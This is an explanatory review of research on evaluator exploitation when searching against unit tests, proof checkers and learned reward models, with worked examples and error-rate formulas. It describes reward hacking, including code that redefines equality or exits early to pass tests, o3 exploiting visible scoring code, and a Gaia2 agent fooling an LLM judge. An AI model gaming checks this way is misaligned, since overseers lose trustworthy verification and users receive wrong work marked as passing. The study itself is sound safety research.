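# Does searching against programmatic verifiers escape evaluator exploitation?

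## Search, evaluators and three ways a check can fail

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer code, one fragment at a time. The choice of each fragment is partly random, so the same request can give different answers. Many AI systems use this variety for search, which means generating many candidate outputs and using an evaluator, an automatic procedure for judging outputs, to choose among them or guide the next ones.

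A search returns whatever its evaluator approves, so a flaw in the evaluator becomes a flaw in the result. When the evaluator is a neural network, enough search finds bad outputs that score well. One possible remedy is to replace the network with an ordinary program, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. Whether that solves the problem depends on what the program checks and how the check can fail.

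### A hundred sorting functions

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. They write ten tests, each pairing an input list with its correct output, such as 3, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 3. A script draws 100 candidate functions from a language model, runs each on the ten lists and keeps one that passes every test. No one reads the rejected functions, and the person may not read the one the script keeps.

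If the script draws independent candidates from a fixed model until one passes, the procedure is resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish it from ranking, or top-score selection, which scores all the candidates and keeps the best. Resampling needs only a pass or fail from the evaluator, not a score.

Iterative refinement works on one candidate at a time. The script shows the model its failed function with some feedback, for example that the list 2, 1 came back unchanged, and requests a corrected version. Tree search keeps several lines of revision open and decides at each step which one to extend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree-search system named AIDE, which picks the most promising program so far and produces a successor by drafting, debugging or improving. The paper compares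 AIDE with two procedures that follow a single chain of revisions, one returning the last version and the other the version with the best score.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters them, and draws most of the next generation from the high scorers. The method is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. The more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. In newer systems, a language model writes the alterations.

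In resampling and ranking, the evaluator acts only on finished candidates and does not influence later ones. In iterative refinement, tree search and evolutionary search, its output affects what the search tries next, so a trick that raises a candidate from six passed tests to seven becomes the starting point for further tricks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model itself to produce accepted outputs more often, whereas search leaves the model unchanged. Both use the same evaluators, though, and much of the evidence on evaluator errors comes from training.

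### Programs and learned judges

A programmatic verifier is code that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate by fixed rules, without learned judgement. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe two main types in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker such as Lean.

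A learned reward model is a neural network trained on examples or human ratings to predict how good an output is. A language model prompted to act as a judge is a closely related kind of evaluator. Evaluators also differ in what they score. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) separates outcome verifiers, which score final answers, from process verifiers, which score the steps leading to them.

Developers often use both programs and learned models as evaluators. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used fixed rules for mathematics problems with definite results, test cases for programming puzzles, and a learned model where no rule would work, as in creative writing.

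### Accepting the wrong, rejecting the right

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct candidate that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write their rates as ρ⁺ = P(accept | wrong) and ρ⁻ = P(reject | correct). A verifier is sound if it has no false positives relative to its stated specification, and complete if it has no false negatives. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

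In search, rejecting a correct candidate does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. If the tests reject a good sorting function because it also prints a stray blank line, the script generates another candidate, which only takes more computing time. Stroebl and colleagues make this argument, but they leave open whether a verifier might in practice reject every correct solution. False negatives would then be harmful, because only wrong candidates could pass. False negatives also do more harm in training than in search. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule checker's mistaken rejections slowed early learning and left the model at 51.82 points, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected them.

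A false positive, by contrast, ends the search. The script returns a wrong function and marks it as passing, the same way it would mark a correct one, and drawing more candidates doesn't help distinguish the two.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for training. They divide accepted answers into correct ones and accepted errors, and consider a monitor with a complete training record of every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. The record has the same probability distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, because the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases. Any alarm that catches accepted errors therefore goes off equally often when there are none.

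The theorem assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A person who reads the code adds such information, and held-out tests, which are not used in the search, add more by giving an estimate of real correctness. Moya and colleagues themselves propose audits to establish whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

### Where a check comes apart

Three steps connect what people want to a passing result, and each can fail separately. Someone writes the goal down as a specification, someone builds a check for that specification, and a computer runs the check.

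**The specification gap** is a difference between the written specification and what people wanted. Suppose the person testing the sorting function stops writing out answers and instead writes a rule that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list obeys the rule, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The rule should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

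Lehman and colleagues recount that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repair" returned an empty list every time. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, written for the proof assistant Coq, includes the requirement those tests lacked. It defines a function f as a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and is a permutation (a rearrangement) of l. The chapter also gives two definitions of "sorted" and has the reader prove them equivalent, which raises confidence in the specification, but it warns that no proof can establish that a specification is the right one.

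**The coverage gap** arises when the check examines only part of the specification, as every finite test suite does for a function with unlimited possible inputs. If the ten tests use only short lists, a function that fails on long ones still passes. Code can also pass by special-casing its output, which means recognising the ten test lists and returning stored answers without sorting.

TimSort, the standard sorting routine in Python, Android and (for lists of objects) Java, shows how much a check can miss. It finds stretches of the list that are already sorted, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the waiting runs in a small array. The programmers chose the array's size by assuming that each waiting run is longer than the next two combined, which would keep the number of waiting runs low. But the code enforced this only for the last few entries. Given run lengths of 120,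 80, 25, 20 and 30, the code merged 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stopped because the last three lengths satisfied the assumption, although 120 is less than 80 + 45.

A list built to repeat this defect eventually overfills the array. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) constructed one with 67,108,864 items, and Java's sort crashed on it. They had found the defect while trying to prove the routine correct. By then, as de Gouw and de Boer note in a shorter account, billions of devices were using TimSort. The defect had survived all that use, which few test suites come near. Even the later proof for the corrected version established only that the routine finishes without crashing, and did not cover whether the output is sorted.

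**The implementation gap** is a bug in the program that runs the check, or an opening that lets the candidate interfere with it. Candidate code often runs in the same process as its tests, so a sorting function could overwrite the comparison function and make every comparison of its output with the right answer report a match. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a version for Python, where an object can define what counts as equal to it. The candidate returns an object defined as equal to everything, and every test passes. Another candidate ends the process with a success code before any test has run.

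GenProg produced something similar through blind variation. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files on disk. One variant deleted those files, and because of how the test code handled missing files, that variant and all the competing ones received perfect scores.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) makes a related distinction between interfering with the evaluator and satisfying a check that tests the wrong thing. The distinction matters for repair because isolating candidates from the test code stops them from overwriting the comparison but not from returning an empty list. A sound verifier has no coverage or implementation gap that lets a wrong candidate through, but a sound check for "ascending order" still accepts the empty list because an empty list counts as sorted.

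### Exploitation without intent

Evaluator exploitation occurs when a candidate scores highly or passes without doing what people meant the evaluator to check. It doesn't require intent. GenProg had no representation of its tests and no plan to defeat them; it varied code and kept what scored well. Resampling from a model that is a mediocre programmer can produce the same result, because some of its faulty functions will happen to pass and the filter keeps them.

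The frequency of exploits can still depend on what the generator can access. METR, which tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. On a second set, where the model could read the entire scoring function, the rate was more than 43 times as high. METR suggests that the visible scoring code may explain the difference, but the second set was also harder and ran with different supporting software.

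### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong version of the case for programmatic checking is that flattery cannot change a program's verdict, so search against one is safe. Learned judges do respond to features unrelated to correctness. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response containing only a colon, and in which single symbols or stock openings raised one judge's average false-positive rate to 80.6%. A confident opening does not affect the result of an equality test in this way.

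Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) make the strong claim in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, writing that "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." DeepSeek's report more mildly describes rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". But Srivastava and Aggarwal concede in the same discussion that a model in training will exploit whatever a non-exhaustive test suite leaves uncovered. They are right, and GenProg's empty list refutes the strong claim for programs in general. The claim could still hold for particular kinds of check, and the leading candidates are proof checkers, which Stroebl and colleagues class as oracles, meaning verifiers without false positives.

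The weak claim is that programmatic checks fail in fewer ways than learned ones, and that their failures are easier to repair. A single exploited proof checker would count heavily against the strong claim, but testing the weak claim requires error rates and a record of what happened after each repair.

Gupta and Joshi compare two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. That favours the weak claim, but it does not extend to every program or every learned model. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, and one learned reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The survey concludes that the direction of error depends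 more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a learned model.

At first glance, programmatic checks seem easier to repair than learned judges. In one study in the same survey, researchers retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it, and its average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found new phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31% of the time. With GenProg, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually closed each loophole and led to properly repaired programs.

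But Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested energy model as the scoring program. The search got an excellent score by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to rule that out, but the next run found another arrangement that scored just as well and broke a different physical law. They then gave up the collaboration.

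## Picking the top answer by a learned score

The physicists who modelled carbon atoms scored them with an ordinary program, but their search kept whatever scored highest, as many systems do with a learned reward model. The effect of this rule as a search grows is clearest with learned scorers, because researchers have tested them with anywhere from one to 60,000 candidates. Some of the damage in those tests comes from the learned judgement and some from taking the top score. Replacing the network with a program removes the learned judgement, but the search may still take the top score.

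### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares repeated sampling with verifier-guided search on mathematics problems. In repeated sampling, a language model writes independent solutions from start to finish. In verifier-guided search, the model proposes several options for the next step, a learned scorer ranks the resulting partial solutions, and the model continues only the highest-ranked ones. The experiments tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The scorer was either an outcome value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, or a process reward model, which rates individual steps.

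Guided search did better with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew and was gone by 16. This pattern appeared in every setting, with either type of scorer. Letting the search choose among more candidate steps at each stage didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. The decline was more severe on difficult problems, which the method is meant to help with, and on problems unlike the scorer's training data.

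The paper's explanation is misranking. When the scorer rates a wrong partial solution above a valid one, the search may drop the valid one. If it drops every valid partial solution, no later step can recover them.

A rough calculation shows why repeated sampling catches up. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step the scorer has a 5% chance of discarding every valid path. The search then ends with a correct solution about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If independent attempts each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that at least one is correct is 36% with two attempts, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. A real search is less likely to discard every valid path when it carries more paths, so its success rate also rises, but in these experiments it rose more slowly than that of repeated sampling.

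The comparison counts a method as successful if at least one of its solutions is correct. This measures whether correct solutions survive the search, but a user who wants one answer still has to choose among the solutions, perhaps with the same unreliable scorer.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the methods on single answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its companion process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Drawing eight complete solutions and keeping the one with the best final score gave 72.7% accuracy. The best guided method reached 71.9%, not a significant difference, and generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer sometimes picked a wrong answer when the model had already produced a correct one.

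Cinquin and colleagues also found that the scores' correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Guided search therefore uses the scores at earlier steps, where they are least reliable. They tested only one model and one scorer but expect the result to hold for scorers with similar faults.

Some of the decline may come from the search method rather than the scorer. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), a tree search modelled on the game-playing system AlphaZero lost accuracy on GSM8K at its largest budget, ending at 53.6%. A version with different rules for choosing among branches kept improving and reached 58.4%. The original favoured the branch it visited most often, even when a better one was available.

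### What happens as n grows

The simplest form of top-score selection, best-of-n, scores answers only after the model has written n complete ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this goes wrong. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and selected answers with smaller models trained to imitate it. The gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell, following R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output and α and β are fitted constants. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions at up to 60,000.

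Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to training methods with no separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, where the measure is whether the answer is right. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from the problem when n is large, and studies a selection rule that doesn't always take the top-scoring answer.

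Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the pattern as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Right answers can score better on average and still lose, because in a large sample the maximum depends heavily on how widely the scores spread. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first improves and then declines towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

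n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7 if the means differ by 1 point and about 3,000 if they differ by 2. A modest improvement in a scorer can therefore postpone the decline far beyond the number of answers any developer would sample, but it doesn't remove the cause.

Yano and colleagues then used six recent reward models to score real answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for an eventual decline. Average accuracy still kept rising. With one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. Those problems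 were grouped together because they showed reward hacking, so the fall doesn't show how common it is, but it does show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems drops sharply.

### One overrated answer in a thousand

A simple example separates the effect of the selection rule from that of the scorer's quality. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. One answer in 1,000 is wrong but has a feature that makes the scorer rank it above all other answers. Otherwise, the scorer ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

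When the highest-scoring answer is chosen, a single overrated answer is enough to ruin the result. If each candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of being overrated, the chance that at least one of n candidates is overrated is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

A pass/fail check with the same defect would accept every correct answer and the one candidate in 1,000 that is overrated, and reject everything else. It would accept 20.1% of candidates, and 0.2/0.201 = 99.5% of those would be correct. If a script returns the first accepted answer, that answer is correct 99.5% of the time, however many candidates the script is allowed to draw. If it can draw only a few, it sometimes returns nothing, which the table counts as a failure.

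| Candidates (n) | Overrated answer present | Top-score selection returns a correct answer | Pass/fail check returns a correct answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.5% |

The top-score column rises and falls much like best-of-n does in the experiments, even though the scorer makes only one kind of mistake and rarely makes it.

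*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formulas. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted. A pass/fail check on n candidates returns a correct answer with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), which rises toward a/s as n grows. Under top-score selection, that probability instead approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which is zero in the example.

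A graded score contains information that a pass/fail verdict omits, so picking the top-scoring answer can be more accurate than relying on verdicts if the highest scores are reliable enough. Iyengar compares the two rules on public data, using a combined score from a system called Weaver and pass/fail verdicts from language-model judges. On MATH-500, taking the top Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

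Part of the difference between reward models and test suites therefore comes from graded versus pass/fail scoring rather than from learning. A developer can turn a reward model into a pass/fail check by accepting any answer above a threshold, and a larger sample then no longer favours the most overrated answer. A program that outputs a graded score, such as a timer for GPU code or a scoring function for mathematical constructions, has the same weakness as a reward model when the search keeps the highest-scoring answer. The search can go wrong even if the program badly overrates only one kind of candidate, as happened with the carbon atoms.

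The rest of the difference comes from how often the evaluator is wrong, which a pass/fail rule can't fix. In the MATH-500 data, a judge picked at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of correct answers but 50.7% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to the question in the example, only 31% of accepted answers would be correct at any n. Asking more judges didn't solve the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judge did, 53.4%.

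The 99.5% doesn't hold for every question, either. If the model were right only once in 10,000 attempts and the overrated answer still appeared once in 1,000, only 9% of accepted answers would be correct. The calculation also assumes that the model keeps giving each answer at the same rate. In iterative refinement or training, feedback from the check can make the overrated answer more common, which lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct.

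### A learned judge inside a programmatic verifier

In many tasks, a program can check only some parts exactly. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for such tasks in *Gaia2*, a benchmark that tests AI agents on a simulated smartphone with jobs such as updating contacts or arranging a meeting. The verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference list. Ordinary code checks that the agent used the right tools and identifiers, in a permissible order and on time. A language model judges only flexible text, such as the wording of an email, because an exact comparison would reject good answers.

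In a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the combined verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged everything.

Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit an early version of it. The exploit appeared in Search tasks, in which the agent looks up information on the phone and reports the answer to the user. The final message is the only action to check in these tasks, so the verdict depended heavily on the language-model judge. The agent began filling its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. In one case, the agent was supposed to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a message in which the agent promised the answer, then wrote nested template commands and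 never gave a name.

The 99% figure is weak evidence against this sort of failure, since the labelled runs came from various models attempting the benchmark and not from an agent rewarded for passing the verifier. Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by having the judge also assess the style of each message, and they saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments. They had to change the judge because none of the verifier's exact checks covered what a message meant.

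## Resampling code until it passes its unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on one input and compares the result with a stored answer. No learned model judges the result, so the rambling messages that fooled the Gaia2 judge would not help a program pass. Unit tests also suit resampling, in which a script draws programs from a model until one passes every test, then returns it. In the earlier example of a pass/fail check, 99.5% of returned answers were correct however many candidates the script could draw, but that figure depended on an invented error rate. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often real test suites accept wrong programs from real models.

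### Grading a small test suite with a larger one

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, each with a written description and a few tests. Researchers later added many more tests and released the expanded sets as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that extra tests like these lowered the scores of 26 models by as much as 19 to 29% and changed the models' ranking.

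Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light, one of the weaker models, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval+ task, and many tasks still had no passing program. They also dropped tasks with suspect tests, including 28 MBPP tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. This suggested the extended tests were faulty.

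One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, answered with this line:

`return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]`

The `int` truncates each number to a whole number. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passes. Given decimals, it turns 2.5 into 2 and 0.5 into 0, which isn't positive. This is a gap in test coverage, and nothing in the code suggests an attempt to beat the tests.

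Another exercise is to remove the odd-length words from a list and sort the rest. A program from CodeT5p 16B first checks whether the list is empty and, if so, stops with an error, whereas the extended tests require it to return an empty list. Whether that is a bug depends on the intended behavior, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that both collections often leave such cases unspecified. Other false positives in their sample are clearer bugs. One program sorts number words but loses the duplicates, and another is too slow on large inputs.

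### A ceiling that no budget lifts

Let p be the chance that a single draw is correct and passes the tests, and q the chance that it is wrong and passes. The script rejects a draw with probability 1 − p − q. To return a correct program on draw k, it must reject k − 1 draws and then draw a correct one, which happens with probability (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × p. Adding up these terms for n draws gives the formula that Iyengar uses for a pass/fail check:

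P(returns a correct program) = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one program passes within n draws. Replacing p with q in the numerator, and leaving the bracket unchanged, gives the chance of returning a wrong program. So a returned program is correct with probability p/(p + q), whatever n is.

Suppose 1% of the model's draws are wrong programs that pass the tests. On an easy task, where the chance p that a draw is correct is 0.5, 98% of returned programs are correct. On a hard task, where p is 0.001, only 9% are, even though wrong programs pass no more often.

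Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same ceiling in *ROC-n-reroll* and add that the script needs 1/(p + q) draws on average to get a pass, which is about 2 for the easy task and 91 for the hard one. A program that passes after dozens of failed draws therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first draw, even though both pass the same tests.

### Easy and hard tasks together

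Real collections mix easy and hard tasks, so whether resampling looks better or worse depends on what one counts. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of task above, with the script allowed n attempts at each. It gives the average value per task if a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and an empty result scores 0.

| Attempts allowed (n) | Tasks with a correct program returned | Tasks with a wrong program returned | Correct share of returned programs | Average value per task |
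|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 96% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 46% | 3% | 94% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 49% | 6% | 90% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 52% | 31% | 62% | −0.74 |
| No limit | 54% | 46% | 54% | −1.32 |

The share of tasks solved rises from 25% to 54%, while the share of returned programs that are correct falls from 96% to 54%. Both percentages count correct programs, but the first is out of all tasks and the second is out of returned programs only. The first can't fall as attempts are added, because further attempts don't replace correct programs the script has already returned. The second falls because the later programs are mostly for hard tasks. At n = 1 the script returns nothing for 74% of tasks, and nearly everything it does return is for the easy half. By n = 10 it has returned a program for almost every easy task, so further attempts mainly add programs for hard tasks, and 10 in 11 of those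 are wrong. With no limit, every task gets a program, so the two percentages have the same denominator and are equal.

Precision on each kind of task stays fixed throughout, at 98% and 9%. Only the mix of tasks changes.

Stroebl and colleagues ran the equivalent calculation on real samples, reshuffling the 200 programs for each HumanEval task 1,000 times. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models compared, even when computing time was treated as free. The proportion of false positives rose with the number of attempts because the models solved most tasks either nearly always or hardly ever, as the table illustrates. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gently for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

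They also summarised the results for Llama 3.1 8B in a simple model. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. In the model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those numbers, the formula gives a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11% after a single attempt, compared with 72% and 28% after unlimited attempts. The attempts after the first therefore add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

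Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who uses the programs. A wrong program may do very little harm to a student who will read the code anyway, but in security software a single subtle bug can outweigh the benefit of many correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues tried several ratios between the harm of a wrong program and the benefit of a correct one, but had no evidence about which ratio fits any real use. Studies that report only the share of tasks solved implicitly assume that wrong programs do no harm, and under that assumption more attempts always look better.

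### Why the curve flattens

In the table, the share of tasks solved levels off at 54% but never drops, because the search on each task stops once a program passes. Under top-score selection, the share could drop, since a later wrong program with a higher score would replace a correct one.

Iyengar confirmed, in a simulation based on real test results, that samples drawn after the first pass are unnecessary. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, stopping at the first pass solved about as many tasks as using the full sampling budget and saved 5 to 25% of that budget.

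The plateau lasts only while the standard for acceptance is fixed. Dorner and colleagues studied scripts that accept the first answer to score above a threshold, and that use more compute by raising the threshold so that fewer answers pass. As the threshold approaches the top of the score range, accuracy converges to that of best-of-n. It may rise or fall toward that value, and small trials can't show which. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any record of accuracy up to a given amount of compute, one scorer consistent with the record ends at 0% accuracy and another at 100%.

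An all-or-nothing test suite has no threshold to raise, so it avoids the problem with top-score selection. But a developer who draws many passing programs and keeps, say, the fastest is selecting by top score again. The formula also does not cover searches in which failed tests shape the next attempt.

### Weaker, stronger and newer models

Stroebl and colleagues found that on both HumanEval and MBPP, the weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families and came largely from the tasks with the poorest tests. It was stronger on tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks they analysed.

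Some weak models therefore cannot catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. If GPT-4o's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs are, no number of attempts closes the gap. This was the case for several models in the study. In the simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy cannot rise above 72%, so resampling cannot match a rival that is correct more than 72% of the time on one attempt.

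Iyengar reanalysed the same samples and ran 80,403 further programs on CodeContests. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar's results and the apparently opposite ones from Stroebl and colleagues can both hold, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 wrong ones, and about 14 of them pass alongside 100 correct programs, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model writes 100 wrong ones, and 31 of them pass alongside 900 correct programs, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

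So a stronger model gives more trustworthy results even though the tests catch a smaller proportion of its mistakes, presumably because those mistakes are subtler. A test suite that filtered an old model's output well may catch few of a new model's mistakes, and Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model changes.

Stroebl and colleagues presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, but their strongest model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and Iyengar's additional programs came from models no newer than that. The formula is arithmetic and holds for any model, but the measured rates are out of date. A current model would solve far more of these short exercises, so both p and the ceiling would be higher.

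In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model on harder tasks, using real issues from software projects collected in SWE-Gym. Each task comes with hidden tests taken from the change that resolved the issue. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 different patches that passed. The researchers counted a patch as a false positive only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By that strict standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were false positives. One patch to a function in the data library pandas passed every test but ignored one of the function's options.

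For another 37.3% of patches, the two judges did not both call the patch correct, but no script settled whether it was. If the judges were right about the patches they both called correct, between 37% and 74% of passing patches were correct. In this collection too, false positives occurred at every level of difficulty, making up 19 to 36% of passing patches, so skipping the tasks that a model rarely solves would not have removed them.

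Zhang and colleagues also found tests that reject correct fixes. Of the tasks in their sample that the model never solved, 74% had such a test, for instance one that calls a private function not mentioned in the issue. For one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the number of passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. These findings bear on a possibility that Stroebl and colleagues left open, that a verifier might reject every correct solution. When p is close to zero because of the tests rather than the model, p/(p + q) is also close to zero, and a longer search mostly finds wrong programs that pass.

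All these tests came with the tasks, but a developer with a new task often has no tests and may ask a model to write them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers judged 21% of model-written tests to be both correct and complete, and another 53.6% to be correct but incomplete. Incomplete coverage is therefore the main source of false positives with model-written tests too.

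### Training on a leaky test suite

Training a model on the same tests might teach it to write more false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked for this in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and thresholds recorded before the data existed. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Half the copies earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other half by passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each version ran with five random seeds. Zhang then scored all the models with extra tests on 292 tasks that none had trained on.

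The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

False positives made up 8.82% of the rewarded programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and confirmed real errors in 47.57%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task ruled out or a time limit. Extended tests can therefore fail correct programs, which also complicates the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who reasoned that any weakness in the extended tests would hide errors and so make the true gap larger. They removed the most obviously broken tasks, but that may not have caught every such case.

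Training did not appear to teach the models to exploit the tests. The share of false positives was at its usual level from the first steps and did not grow. Untrained copies of the models already made the same characteristic mistakes, which the tests failed to catch. A false positive and a correct program earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither when both appear among the eight attempts at a task. But in about 12% of the groups of attempts with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the reward favoured wrong code. Two other model families behaved much the same, and the false-positive share did not grow in runs of 800 steps, although for one family that check would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

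The experiment shows that lenient tests can raise a training score by several points with no matching gain in ability, so reward on the training tasks is a poor measure of progress. It is weaker evidence that lenient tests are harmless. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. The data cannot exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be between a quarter and a half of that improvement. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short training runs.

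The result also doesn't remove the limit on what resampling can achieve. Zhang's held-out score averages over everything a model writes, whereas resampling returns only the programs that pass the tests, including wrong ones. A user can therefore get a wrong program even if the flawed tests haven't made the model worse.

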